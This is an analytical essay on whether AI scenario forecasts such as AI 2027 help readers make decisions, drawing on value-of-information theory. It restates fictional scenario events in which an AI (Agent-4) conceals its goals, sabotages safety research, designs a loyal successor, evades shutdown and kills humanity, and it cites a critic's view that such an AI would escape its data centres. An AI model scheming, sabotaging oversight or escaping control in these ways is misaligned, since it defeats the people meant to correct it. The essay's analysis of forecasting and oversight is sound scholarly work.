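# Whether AI scenario forecasts help their audiences make decisions

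## AI scenario forecasts and their intended readers

An AI scenario forecast is a detailed, dated story about the next few years of artificial intelligence, offered as its authors' best guess at what will happen. The best known is *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues. In it, AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and surpass humans at every mental task by December. In one of its two endings, they kill almost everyone in 2030. Readers who find this even partly convincing will want to know what they should do differently. *AI 2027* deliberately limits itself to prediction and leaves that question for later work.

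The blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, drew his own lessons from the scenario in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025). He argues that if events move as fast as in the story, neither a grassroots campaign nor legislation will arrive in time, and safety will depend on people inside the AI companies. He therefore opposes campaigns that urge safety-minded staff to quit, and wonders whether more such people should join, though he tells readers to consult better-informed people before acting on the idea. He also suggests that companies publish their safety cases (written arguments that a system is safe to use), voluntarily or under compulsion, so that hundreds of people could check their plans instead of tens. These lessons give safety researchers, and perhaps legislators, something to consider, but offer very little to most other readers.

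Four terms are common in this literature. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches most people at most cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best human at every cognitive task. Timelines are estimates of when AI will reach a given level of ability. Takeoff is the progression from about human-level AI to superintelligence, and a fast takeoff is one that takes months or a year or two.

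### Four ways of writing about the future

A plain forecast is a statement of what will happen, or how likely it is, that events can later prove right or wrong. The footnotes to *AI 2027* contain several. One, which anyone can check against published scores, is that coding agents in mid-2025 would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs.

A scenario describes one way the future could go and need not include a claim about how likely that is. A scenario forecast does include one, but the claim is weaker than it sounds. *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, told the journalist Jasmine Sun (2025), in *forecasts vs. fiction*, that the exact sequence of events in the scenario is extremely unlikely, since every added detail lowers its probability. He expects real events to broadly resemble the story.

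Exploratory scenarios come in contrasting sets, usually without probabilities, and the user tests a plan against each one. The UK Government Office for Science published such a set, *AI Scenarios 2030*, in June 2026. Its five futures range from "Slow Burn", where AI progress slows and causes less disruption than people expected, to "Take-Off", where AI outperforms experts at nearly all cognitive tasks and misaligned systems, whose goals differ from those their developers intended, pose severe risks. The office did not assess how likely each future is. It also left out any action by the UK government so that a department can add its own policy and see how it performs.

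A prescriptive scenario describes a recommended course of action and its results. AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, published one in July 2026 called *AI 2040*. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. AI Futures Project calls the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction".

It helps readers to know which kind they are reading, because each can go wrong in a different way. The coding forecast was wrong if the agents scored 60%. "Slow Burn" is not a mistake if AI takes off, provided another scenario in the set prepared the department for that. *AI 2040* could be good advice even if the world it describes never arrives, and it could be bad advice if its plan would fail when somebody tried it. Scenario forecasts are harder to classify, because forecasters ask readers to judge them as predictions, but few people read a story about the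 end of the world only to check later whether it was right.

### The story and its fork

*AI 2027* follows OpenBrain, an American company invented to avoid singling out a real one, and its Chinese rival DeepCent. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research. By early 2026, its models let it improve its algorithms 50% faster than it could without them. The "superhuman coder" arrives in March 2027. This AI does the coding work of AI research as well as the best human, but faster and cheaply enough to run in many copies. By August, AI can do all the cognitive work of AI research to the same standard, and in December it reaches superintelligence. *AI 2027* calculates the gaps between these milestones by estimating how long each stage would take if only humans worked on the software, then shortening that estimate to allow for the AI's help.

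In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's newest system in September 2027, Agent-4, has goals of its own and conceals them. Safety staff find only circumstantial evidence of this. After a whistleblower leaks their memo to the *New York Times*, the government sends its own people to join the company's managers on an Oversight Committee. The committee must decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while DeepCent, a Chinese rival, is two months behind.

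*AI 2027* has two endings, which diverge when OpenBrain's oversight committee votes on whether to slow down. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4, the company's AI, designs a successor that serves Agent-4, and the successor wins the trust of the company and then of the government. The American and Chinese AIs eventually strike a bargain that produces an AI named Consensus-1, which releases biological weapons in mid-2030. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. Outside researchers join the project and catch Agent-4 in contradictory lies, and OpenBrain shuts it down and builds weaker systems whose reasoning people can read. Superintelligence still arrives, in April 2028, with humans in control of it, but *AI 2027* leaves open whether the committee ever hands its power back to elected bodies.

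In the scenario, humanity's survival depends on two members of a fictional ten-person committee changing their votes, a decision in which readers have no part. The writers Jessica Dai and Saffron Huang have objected that the scenario obscures the influence people do have.

### How the authors worked, and what they wanted

AI 2027 was written one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, and each new period assumed that the earlier ones had happened. The authors then discarded the full draft and repeated the process. They wrote the race ending first, then added the slowdown ending because they wanted a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. They found the slowdown ending harder to write because they had to reach a good result from a bad starting position.

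Kokotajlo told Sun that he and Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a strong competitive record, began the work by themselves. Thomas Larsen, who had worked on AI policy in Washington, joined them, followed by Jonas Vollmer and Romeo Dean. Scott Alexander joined towards the end and rewrote the text several times to make it readable. Kokotajlo estimated that the project took about five people working full time for more than half a year. When the drafting reached the strange parts of 2027, the team stopped repeatedly to run tabletop exercises, about 25 in all. These are structured games in which participants play the actors in a scenario and decide what they do. The largest round of outside comment came at the end of December 2024, when more than 100 people left notes on the draft.

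The games changed what the authors thought. In one, a player proposed using very capable AI to build lie detectors that work on humans. Two governments negotiating a treaty could then check each other's good faith, and a president could test his staff for loyalty, which in that game led to a coup and a countercoup. Kokotajlo said nobody on the team had been considering this before the game.

AI 2027 is better supported up to the end of 2026, where it mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. Its authors say their uncertainty grows substantially after that. They think progress from an AI that does most of a research engineer's job to one that is better than everyone at everything could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster than in the story. The year in the title was their single most likely year for AGI at the time of publication, but their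 median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2035.

The *AI 2027* team had less to extrapolate from when forecasting politics. They asked people at Washington think tanks and some congressional staff how things were developing, but by Kokotajlo's account nobody knew, so the team used its best guess. As he recalls, an earlier draft had California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, becoming law. The bill failed, and the published version has essentially no meaningful regulation. Officials who read *AI 2027* to learn what they could do are therefore relying on one of its less well-supported parts.

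*AI 2027* states its purpose directly: "Our goal is predictive accuracy." A footnote adds that some people mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of creating a self-fulfilling prophecy, but that the authors are not doing this and hope none of their scenario comes true. A box where the scenario splits into two endings warns readers not to treat the slowdown ending as a roadmap, and a reminder at the close of that ending repeats the warning. The ending was the authors' best guess at how humans might most plausibly keep control from that starting position, and they think it rests on optimistic technical assumptions. They do say that slowing down is the better of the two choices, but they endorse much less of what follows in that ending.

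There is a decent argument for this restraint. Kokotajlo thinks most fiction is dangerous to learn from because writers arrange events to entertain or to prove a point. If he had arranged *AI 2027* to support a particular policy, the story would have been worthless as evidence for that policy. The drawback is that readers must find the lesson themselves.

AI 2027 sought responses mainly from people who already had views about the future of AI. It invited critics to write rival scenarios and promised thousands of dollars in prizes. About 15 entries arrived, most of which Kokotajlo judged to be of very low quality. Its authors also wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI seem to be aiming for something like the slowdown ending, and said they would love to see each company sketch its goal in about ten pages.

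### An exercise for the people writing

The format began as an exercise for the people writing the scenarios rather than a way of informing the public. In June 2021 AI Impacts, a small group that studies the future of AI, held a two-day online workshop organised by Kokotajlo and Katja Grace and announced in *Vignettes Workshop (AI Impacts)* (2021). Under the plan in Kokotajlo's *Vignettes workshop* (2021), participants would write plausible future histories, read one another's, and criticise the implausible parts ("Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?"), then revise their histories and repeat the process. The organisers promised that this would help people better understand their own views.

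Kokotajlo remembers that some participants, like him, wrote timelines with dates, while many others invented a character and described a day in that person's life in 2035. He expanded his timeline over the following weeks and posted it in August 2021 as *What 2026 looks like*. He used the method his team would use later, writing a history of 2022, taking it as given, then writing 2023, and so on to 2026. He worked forwards because, he argued, most authors start from an ending and arrange the story to reach it, whereas reality "proceeds from past to future".

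His stated reasons for writing the 2021 post mostly concern the writer. Working through a concrete example can show its author that a possibility is more or less plausible than it had seemed. He also thought serious discussion of the future was too abstract, and that stories with dates and numbers could complement it. He hoped, too, for a collection of such pieces that his colleagues at the Center on Long-Term Risk, where he then worked, could use in discussing strategy. Such a collection could have helped specific people with something close to a decision. But they already worked on the problem and could argue with him, and much of what they could learn would come from those arguments. A stranger who reads the finished post four years later has had no part in them. The post's predictions were accurate enough to get its successor attention, though its admirers concede some misses.

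### Whom the newer works address

Governments and consultants were using exploratory scenarios long before anyone wrote them about AI, and these scenarios generally start from a named user. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, produced in 2023 and published in April 2025, was meant to help policymakers explore the implications of different futures. *The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), was also written for policymakers, with the European Union particularly in mind. It has five scenarios that split into ten endings. CFG took advice from an independent group of experts and informally compared notes with other scenario projects, including *AI 2027*. *Four Scenarios for AI in 2030*, an article that Wharton School senior fellow Snyder published in November 2026, is for companies.

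| Work | Author | Stated audience | Stated purpose | Scenarios | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen, Dean and Alexander | Anyone willing to debate it, especially people more optimistic than the authors | Predictive accuracy; a broad conversation about where AI is heading | One, with two endings | For the dates of milestones, not for the endings |
| GO-Science, *AI Scenarios 2030* | UK Government Office for Science | Specialist and non-specialist policymakers | Developing and stress-testing policy | Five | Outside the scope |
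| CFG, *The future of AI* | Centre for Future Generations | Policymakers | Finding policies that hold up across a range of futures | Five, with two endings each | None beside the scenarios, which CFG chose as plausible and diverse |
| AI Futures Project, *AI 2040* | Larsen, Dean, Halstead, Lifland, Greenblatt and Kokotajlo | None named in the announcement | Recommending a plan | One recommended path | Only "plausible enough to aim for" |
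| Snyder, *Four Scenarios for AI in 2030* | Scott Snyder, Wharton School | Business leaders | Planning a company's future with AI | Four | Offered as different trajectories to plan around |

The works for policymakers leave readers to answer the opening question, but in a more workable form. GO-Science encourages each policy team to take a scenario and ask what such a world would mean for its own area. A transport official can at least begin on that, but she has to supply the options herself, and the five scenarios don't indicate which of them deserves most of her time.

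*AI 2040* gives definite advice, but only a handful of people could act on it. It recommends a deal between all major world powers and a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Even on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers know this literature well, one commenter in the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* (2026) had always struggled to understand who these scenarios are for. The commenter wrote that politicians neither know nor care what an acausal trade is (a term from decision theory for cooperation between parties who cannot communicate), and that much of the piece was probably too strange to persuade them.

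## What makes a forecast relevant to a decision

A forecast is relevant to a decision if it can change which option the person or body making the decision should choose. Asking whose choice a scenario could change therefore helps identify whom it is for. Economists measure what such a change is worth by the value of information, which is how much better someone can expect a decision to turn out if they get the information before making it.

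The idea long predates concern about AI timelines. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026) traces its formal study to David Blackwell's work on comparing experiments, with later contributions from Morris DeGroot and from Ronald Howard, whose paper *Information Value Theory* appeared in 1966. Most early applied studies estimated the value of weather information to farmers. Some of the clearest writing on the subject is by people who had to assess whether satellites and military sensors were worth their cost.

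### The formula

Suppose a decision maker has several options and does not know which state the world is in. U(a, s) is how good the result of option a would be, by her own standards, if the true state were s. She gives each state a probability p(s). The best result she can expect is

V(p) = maxₐ Σₛ p(s) · U(a, s)

In words, she works out the average result of each option, weighted by how likely each state is, and takes the highest. Then some information arrives, she revises her probabilities from p to q, and she chooses again, now expecting V(q). Before the information arrives she doesn't know what q will be, so she averages over the possibilities:

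Value of information = E[V(q)] − V(p)

This is the standard modern definition. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) states it for someone who updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule. For such a person, the possible values of q average to p, because if she expected the news to raise her estimate, she should have raised it already.

That property explains why information has no value for a choice it cannot change, however much she learns about the world. If she ignores the news and keeps the option that looked best beforehand, her expected result is still V(p), so any gain has to come from cases where the news makes a different option better. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019) proves that the value is zero exactly when the option that was best beforehand is certain to remain best, or tied for best, whatever she learns.

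### A funder with two projects

Suppose a funder can pay for one of two safety projects, one quick and one slow. The value of each depends on the arrival date of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In whatever units the funder cares about, the quick project is worth 10 if transformative AI arrives by 2030 and 4 if it arrives later. The slow project is worth 2 if transformative AI arrives by 2030 and 12 if it arrives later.

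| Chance of arrival by 2030 | Expected worth, quick project | Expected worth, slow project | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.2 | 10.0 | Slow |
| 40% | 6.4 | 8.0 | Slow |
| 45% | 6.7 | 7.5 | Slow |
| 50% | 7.0 | 7.0 | Either |
| 60% | 7.6 | 6.0 | Quick |

The funder's initial estimate is 40%, so she plans to pay for the slow project. A forecast that moves her to 45% doesn't change that plan, but one that moves her to 60% does, because she then expects 7.6 from switching and 6.0 from staying with the slow project.

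If she knew for certain when transformative AI would arrive, she would always pick the right project. She thinks she would then have a 40% chance of getting 10 and a 60% chance of getting 12, for an average of 11.2. Without that information she expects 8.0, so perfect information is worth 3.2 to her, and no real forecast can be worth more.

Real forecasts are usually worth a good deal less. Say she can commission a study that she expects to leave her at either 60% or 20%, with equal chances. She would then expect either 7.6 or 10.0, an average of 8.8, so the study is worth 0.8. A study that could only leave her at 45% or 35% is worth nothing for this choice, however careful the work. (Two such studies might still be worth something together, if both pushed her the same way and took her past 50%.)

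*The Value of Information* (Macauley 2005), a paper prepared for NASA, reproduces a textbook example of the same kind. A farmer can harvest everything today and make $40,000 whatever the weather. Or he can spread the work over two days and make $45,000 if tomorrow is dry, but $22,500 if it rains heavily. He should spread the work only if the chance of heavy rain is below about 22%. A perfect weather forecast is worth the most to him, about $3,900, when the chance is at that threshold, because both options then have the same expected return. If he is already certain about tomorrow's weather, he will pay nothing for a forecast, even if he is wrong.

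The funder's curve has the same shape. Perfect information is worth 4.0 to her when her probability is 50%, 0.8 at 10%, and nothing at 0% or 100%. By their own estimates, then, people who are sure that AGI is imminent, or sure that it is a fantasy, would gain little from a timelines forecast, though they may be the people who need one most.

A forecast that has no value for one decision may still matter to another. Suppose the funder must also decide whether to sign a long office lease, which makes sense only if the chance of early arrival is below 43%. The forecast of 45% matters to the lease, though not to the grant. The title of *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* refers to this idea. Critics should therefore be careful about calling a scenario useless, since they would need to know every choice its readers face, while someone who calls it useful only needs to name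 one choice it helps with.

### Why two readers can accept a forecast and choose differently

A forecast estimates how likely different outcomes are, but readers must decide how much they value each outcome and identify their own options. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of AGI forecasting published by the RAND Corporation. Two decision makers can accept the same forecast and reach different conclusions because their values, feasible options, constraints and tolerance for risk differ. For example, an official and a venture capitalist may weigh security risks against the benefits of innovation differently.

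Three AI models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) wrote most of the RAND report's prose from outlines by the lead researcher, and the human authors reviewed, corrected and revised it. The errors they caught included wrong dates, misattributed quotations, citations of papers that did not exist, and claims stated more confidently than the sources allowed. At the end, each coauthor separately checked every reference. This history matters more for the report's generalisations about how decision makers have used forecasts than for arguments readers can check themselves, such as the one about identical forecasts.

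Three other funders could accept the 60% forecast without it changing their decisions. The first cares more about the world after 2030 and values the slow project at 18 if AI arrives late. She expects 8.4 from it and 7.6 from the quick one, so she rightly stays with the slow project. The second has the original numbers, but his board will close the programme if a grant turns out to be worth less than 4, so he would have chosen the quick project even at 40%. The third must spend her money by December, and the slow project cannot start until spring, so she can fund only the quick one.

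Whether *AI 2027* is relevant to a decision therefore depends on the reader and the choice they face. Sarma and colleagues could have been more careful about this when they called the change in Kokotajlo's AGI estimate, from about 2027 to about 2030, "a distinction of limited operational consequence". That is right for an agency that should start hiring technical staff now in either case. But a researcher choosing in early 2026 between a one-year project and a four-year project could choose differently depending on which estimate they used.

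The RAND report also sorts policies by how much they depend on timelines. It treats technical expertise in government, the capacity to test AI systems, ways of tracking progress and forums for international coordination as priorities on any timeline. Strict safety requirements in the near term make sense only if timelines are short, while waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense only if they are long. By the formula, a better timelines forecast has no value for deciding whether to pursue the policies that are priorities on any timeline. Sarma and colleagues anticipate this objection and answer that, with better forecasting, officials would know when to revisit the policies that do depend on timelines. They want agencies to set triggers for doing so.

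That is a fair answer, but the always-worthwhile list depends more on timelines than its label suggests. The same report acknowledges that many of these preparations would not be ready in time on the shortest credible timelines. An official who believed in those timelines would have good reason to drop the slow items and work only on what she could finish within a year.

### Four conditions

Anyone who claims that a scenario forecast helps its audience decide needs four premises:

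1. The audience has options.
2. The content favours one option over another.
3. The content is reliable enough to act on.
4. It arrives in time, and in a form the audience can use.

A forecast has value for a given reader's choice only if it meets all of these conditions.

People have real options only if they can feasibly take actions that lead to different results. Kuwayama (2021), in *Value of Science 105*, imagines a costly system that predicts asteroid impacts with great accuracy. If people can deflect an asteroid, the system might save them. If they can do nothing effective, it brings society little benefit, despite the high stakes. Macauley uses the same reasoning to explain why better storm forecasts often do little for people in poor countries, who have few ways to act on them. Washburn, in *Bits, Bangs, or Bucks?*, a paper from the Naval Postgraduate School, recalls a general's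 worry that soldiers with more information might "just die smarter". Washburn adds that people will seek out information, and even pay for it, when they can't use it to affect the outcome.

A forecast can contain a lot of information without favouring any option. In Washburn's example, a gunner is deciding whether to fire at a tank. The tank is probably Red, the enemy's colour, but there is a 10% chance that it is Blue. Its serial number is equally likely to be odd or even. The gunner needs to know the colour, but learning it provides only 0.469 bits of information by Shannon's entropy, the standard mathematical measure of uncertainty, while learning whether the serial number is odd or even provides 1 bit.

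A detailed scenario contains many details that don't matter to a given reader's decision, and which ones matter depends on the reader. In *AI 2027*, the world's AI draws 38 gigawatts of power at the end of 2026, and OpenBrain has annual revenue of $35 billion. A power company deciding how much to build might care a great deal about the gigawatts, but a safety researcher choosing a topic probably has no use for either figure. Readers often need to know how the outcome would differ if they acted, which neither figure shows. This is why Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to answer conditional questions.

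How reliable a forecast must be depends on how far the reader is from changing her decision. Suppose a forecaster tells the original funder 60%, when her own estimate is 40%. If she only partly trusts him and her new estimate stays below 50%, she still funds the slow project. If she adopts his 60% but her first estimate was right, she chooses a project worth 6.4 over one worth 8.0, and the forecast leaves her 1.6 worse off. The formula omits this risk because it assumes that she gives the evidence its proper weight.

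An imperfect forecast can still be relevant to a decision. Washburn describes a study of air strike planning in which a fallible weather forecast raised the expected score, defined as the value of targets destroyed minus aircraft lost, from 119.4 to 139.7. For AI, the RAND report rates trends in computing power as a highly robust signal and predictions of specific years as a weak one. Forecasts therefore provide better evidence for a decision that depends on how many data centres companies will build than for one that depends on whether AGI arrives in 2029.

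Timing and form determine whether people use information. Kuwayama reports a study in which satellite data on toxic algae led managers to close Utah Lake seven days earlier than they otherwise would have, and about 400 fewer people fell ill. The same data would not have helped with that decision if it had arrived a week later. AI could make it harder to deliver information in time. Sarma and colleagues warn that if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s, annual assessments will come too slowly to inform decisions.

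Information is also worth less when it takes more money or effort to use. Macauley cites a finding by the US National Research Council that most state and local decision makers lacked the money, staff and equipment to use satellite data that could have helped them. A transport official can read an AI scenario without special equipment, but then has to work out what an intelligence explosion would mean for roads.

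### What else a forecast can be good for

A forecast can have merits without being relevant to a decision. Critics and admirers of scenarios often fail to address each other's arguments because they have different merits in mind.

Accuracy is the quality most easily confused with relevance. It matters to a decision when an error would change what someone chooses. *AI 2027*'s forecast for SWE-bench Verified could have been exactly right without giving most readers a reason to do anything differently. An inaccurate forecast can also be good enough. If the best estimate is 65% and a forecaster tells the funder 90%, he is badly off, but she still picks the right project because both figures lead to the same choice.

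Vividness affects who reads a forecast and how much they remember. Good writing, like Scott Alexander's in *AI 2027*, helps a forecast meet the condition about usable form. It can also impair judgement if a reader raises a probability estimate from 40% to 60% because a scene was gripping rather than because the evidence was strong.

A scenario can also motivate people without changing which option they should choose. Suppose a student already believes that safety research is the best career open to him but keeps putting off his applications. He reads a scenario, gets scared and applies. That may be an excellent result, but the formula leaves out this benefit because it is based on the assumption that people take the best option as soon as they know what it is. Fear can just as easily motivate people to do something useless.

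Agenda-setting comes closer to decision relevance. A minister who reads a scenario might ask her staff for a briefing, and the scenario may have been relevant to that choice about how to use their time. But the choice is a small one, and the briefing could lead to no change in policy. Evidence that officials are talking about a scenario is therefore far from enough to show that it helped them decide what to do.

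Authors also learn by writing scenarios, which was the format's original purpose. Sarma and colleagues likewise think that making forecasts can clarify the options for long-term preparation. They compare it with defence planning, where officials prepare for plausible and dangerous contingencies without first agreeing on how likely they are.

If a plan for a crisis over Taiwan is worth having at any probability above 2%, planners gain nothing by arguing over whether the chance is 10% or 20%.

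### An option the reader had not considered

The definition fits less well when a reader learns of a new option. Suppose an official reads the part of *AI 2027* where the government puts its own people on OpenBrain's Oversight Committee. She finds the story far-fetched, and her estimate of when AGI will arrive doesn't change. But it had never occurred to her that a government could place staff inside an AI company, and she decides this would be a better use of her budget than what she had planned.

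The scenario is decision-relevant by the plain definition, because she should now choose something different. It is not decision-relevant by the formula, which takes the list of options as given, because none of her probabilities changed. The definition gives the better answer here, since the formula describes someone who already knows everything she could do, and hardly anyone is in that position with AI.

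The gain from learning of a new option can be measured in the same units. Suppose the original funder learns of an adaptable project that is worth 9 no matter when transformative AI arrives. At 40% she now expects 9.0 instead of 8.0, so learning of the project was worth 1.0. Perfect information about the date is now worth 2.2 to her instead of 3.2, because she has a decent choice in either case. The 1.0 and the 2.2 add up to the original 3.2.

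Quiggin (2013), in *The value of information and the value of awareness*, proves a similar result for people who are unaware of some possible states of the world. He defines the value of awareness as the improvement in their expected return when they take all the states into account. Under his assumptions, the value of awareness and the value of information add up to a constant, so one falls as the other rises. His main theorem is about missing states, not missing options, so the funder's case is an analogy. The sum is constant in her case because the adaptable project is never the best one once she knows the date.

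A new option can matter even if she doesn't take it. Suppose that instead of the adaptable project she hears of an emergency project, worth 14 if AI arrives by 2030 and nothing if it arrives later. At a 40% chance of arrival by 2030, its expected value is only 5.6, so she still funds the slow project. But perfect information is now worth 4.8 to her, up from 3.2, because she would have a better project to fund if she learned that AI would arrive by 2030. *Making Information More Valuable* (2022) shows more generally that adding options cannot lower the value of information as long as an option that was best before is still best. A scenario could help a reader in this way by giving her a backup plan, which would make later forecasts more worth following.

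The definition should therefore count new options, though their value comes from the idea rather than the prediction. A one-page list of things governments could do about AI companies might have helped the official just as much, and the idea would have been equally useful to her if every date in *AI 2027* were wrong. So readers' reports that a scenario gave them ideas are not evidence that its forecasts were useful to them. A new option also has to meet the same conditions as any other. If the official has no authority to place staff in a company, she can't act on the option, as in the asteroid example.

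A scenario may also make its readers' decisions worse. *The value of information under unawareness* (Galanis, 2015) shows that free information can harm a decision maker who is unaware of some possibilities, whereas in the standard model it never can, because she can always ignore it. She may misread what the information reveals and choose worse as a result, even if her beliefs about everything she is aware of are correct. Readers of a single scenario are plausibly in this position, since they learn about the dangers and remedies its authors thought of and may take them for the full set. The official has compared her new idea with her old plan, but not with anything the scenario left out.

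## Describing a trend and locating a choice

An official who gets an idea from a scenario still has to work out when she could use it and what it would change. Saffron Huang, who studies the effects of AI on society at the AI company Anthropic, looked for that kind of help in *AI 2027* and did not find it. She posted a complaint online shortly after the scenario came out, then talked it over with her friend Jessica Dai on the podcast of Reboot, a weekly publication about technology. Dai and Huang, in *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted* (2025), argue roughly as follows:

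1. Readers can affect how AI turns out.
2. A useful account of the future would show them where.
3. *AI 2027* presents events as simply unfolding.
4. So its readers, even those who work in AI, cannot find their own decisions in it.

Huang thinks everyone helps shape the future, especially people who write and read such reports. Dai contrasts AI with the choice of a new pope, which people made forecasts about but could not influence.

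Huang wanted to read about the main causes of AI progress and what people could do to change its direction. Dai wanted *AI 2027* to mark the tipping points in its story and say what a company, a government or somebody else could have done differently at each one. Her model is climate science, where forecasts often come with a recommended action. She compares *AI 2027* to a climate scientist writing *The Ministry for the Future*, Kim Stanley Robinson's novel about global warming, and offering nothing more.

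To Dai, the scenario reads like a film playing out in front of the viewer, and to Huang it is like a train that keeps moving forward. Huang imagines somebody who already works in AI asking, "Where do my decisions come in?" She is such a person herself, and she says she got nothing from the report about what she could do. (She and Dai also worry that the story discourages people and could help to bring itself about, but the argument about leverage doesn't depend on that.)

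### Kokotajlo's replies

Kokotajlo answered Huang online. By Huang's account, he said that his team would later publish a positive vision and policy recommendations, which would make more sense to people who already understood where things were heading by default. He also said that there are "no adults in the room", so he preferred a broad public conversation to asking a handful of powerful people to privately use their influence.

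The point about the default is a good one, because a policy's value is the difference between what happens with it and what happens without it. But the default is only half of that comparison. Huang asked why the *AI 2027* team hadn't waited and released both halves together. The team says almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks. The full recommendations came out fifteen months after the scenario, as *AI 2040*, and many of the original visitors probably never saw them.

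When Sun put the critics' complaints to Kokotajlo in an interview, he gave a different answer. He described the future as a branching tree of possibilities, with *AI 2027* as one path through it. His team was then working on two more branches that would split off before the existing fork, one of which would show people carrying out the team's recommendations. This deals with the charge that he thinks the future is fixed, but it doesn't help a reader of the 2025 text find the other branches.

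He also told Sun that he would feel silly warning everyone about a cliff ahead while asking them not to talk about it in case the bus driver accelerated. He said the best hope is to get the driver to brake. The comparison works as a defence of speaking up, but it also shows what Huang and Dai are missing. A passenger who hears about the cliff wants the driver to brake, but she doesn't know how to make him do it or whether anyone else can reach the brake.

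### What counts as a choice point

A choice point is a moment when a named actor has at least two feasible options that lead to different outcomes. Describing one requires saying who is choosing, when, what the options are, and how their outcomes would differ. The sentence "Society must decide how fast to go" doesn't identify a specific actor, a time, or the outcomes of going faster or slower.

A chance event can also determine which path the future takes, without anyone choosing it. An important one occurs in *AI 2027* in September 2027, when Agent-3, the older AI that helps oversee Agent-4, finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some safety tasks. This suggests that Agent-4 had been quietly sabotaging the work. *AI 2027* concedes in a footnote that such scheming could very plausibly have gone unnoticed, in which case the Oversight Committee would have had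 no evidence to discuss.

People can change the odds of a chance event even though they can't choose the result. According to the same footnote, a real company might not put much effort into looking for such signs. A company that looked harder would presumably be more likely to find them, so deciding how hard to look is a choice point that comes well before September.

Whether something counts as choice or chance also depends on the reader. The committee's vote is a choice for its members, but for a nurse in Leeds it is effectively chance, unless she can make one result more likely.

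A little algebra helps here. Let q be the chance that the committee votes to slow down. Let S be the chance that humans stay in control if it does, and R the chance that they stay in control if it doesn't. The overall chance that humans stay in control is then

q · S + (1 − q) · R

Raising q by d raises the overall chance of survival by d · (S − R). A reader deciding whether to try therefore needs to estimate both how far she could move the vote (d) and how much the vote matters (S − R). Taken at face value, the two endings of *AI 2027* put S at 1 and R at 0, so raising the chance of a slowdown from 30% to 40% would raise the chance of survival by ten percentage points. If a slowdown would lead to survival only one time in ten, the same increase would add one point. *AI 2027* covers how much the vote matters at length but includes hardly anything about how far an outsider could move it.

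### The committee's vote

*AI 2027* explicitly marks only one fork, which meets most of the definition. In October 2027, the Oversight Committee can vote to accept the chief executive's compromise, which keeps Agent-4 in use with extra safety training and better monitoring, or to slow down and reassess. Each decision leads to one of the two endings.

No single member can make this choice alone, because if one of the six in the majority changes sides, the vote is 5–5, and the story has no rule for breaking a tie. Huang finds it bleak that two random people should settle the fate of the universe, and calls this a very "neat" understanding of power.

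More importantly for a reader who wants to influence such a vote, the story doesn't explain what changes it. In the slowdown ending, the committee acts because of "immense public pressure" and its own fears about Agent-4. But the newspaper leak, the public backlash and the researchers' briefing all happen before the fork, so the members who vote to continue have felt the same pressure and heard the same warnings. The reader can't tell whether a bigger protest would have won two more votes.

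The debate before the vote is more helpful. Those who want to continue say that the evidence against Agent-4 is inconclusive. They add that DeepCent is only two months behind, so slowing down would give away America's lead unless the government could sabotage the Chinese project or negotiate a treaty at the last minute. Better evidence, a longer lead, or a treaty that diplomats had prepared in advance might therefore have changed some minds. Researchers could work on the evidence for years beforehand, and officials could work on the lead and the treaty. Huang and Dai are a little unfair to the scenario here, although readers do have to work this out for themselves.

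People also disagree about how much the vote matters. Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that has long warned about AI takeover, reviewed the scenario in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*. He admires the scenario and recommends it, but he considers the race ending its only realistic path and finds "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles" in the slowdown ending.

Harms expects that Agent-4 would have read *AI 2027* and would know that a committee might shut it down, so it would escape from its data centres first. He doubts that Donald Trump or Xi Jinping would take the danger of misaligned AI so seriously. He also thinks that if either the United States or China rolled back its models, the other would overtake it. If both paused, he expects enthusiasts would carry the models to other countries and start again. In his view, only a global moratorium seems likely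 to work, and it would be extremely hard to achieve.

Another critic, Wei Dai, asked why Agent-4 doesn't fight back when OpenBrain locks the shared memory that Agent-4's copies use to coordinate. In the *AI 2027* team's published reply, Kokotajlo called this a good objection. He suggested that Agent-4 might be brilliant at AI research but worse at office politics, or that the committee might act before Agent-4 could find out. He also allowed that the objection might make the slowdown ending less plausible. In a passage that Huang read aloud to Dai, the team attributed that ending's success partly to luck, rude awakenings, hard technical work and "virtuous people winning power struggles".

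The vote gets credit for a good ending that also depends on at least one later decision. In November 2027 of the slowdown branch, the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to close the advanced AI projects of the five American companies trailing OpenBrain. OpenBrain buys most of their computing power, and its share of the world's total rises from 20% to 50%. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has already lost its technical lead over DeepCent by slowing down, and its advantage in computing power lets it regain that lead. If the President had refused, the committee's vote might have let DeepCent win the race.

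The vote would matter even less if OpenBrain had close competitors at home, because the committee governs only OpenBrain and couldn't slow the others. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026), a later scenario that starts from the same story, gives OpenBrain two strong American rivals, each only a month behind.

This does not make the vote unimportant. But if Harms is right, S is well below 1, and a campaigner who could influence only one decision might do better to pick one made before the vote.

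### Three choices the story passes over

*AI 2027* mentions many earlier decisions and some later ones, then moves on. Three of them seem especially important.

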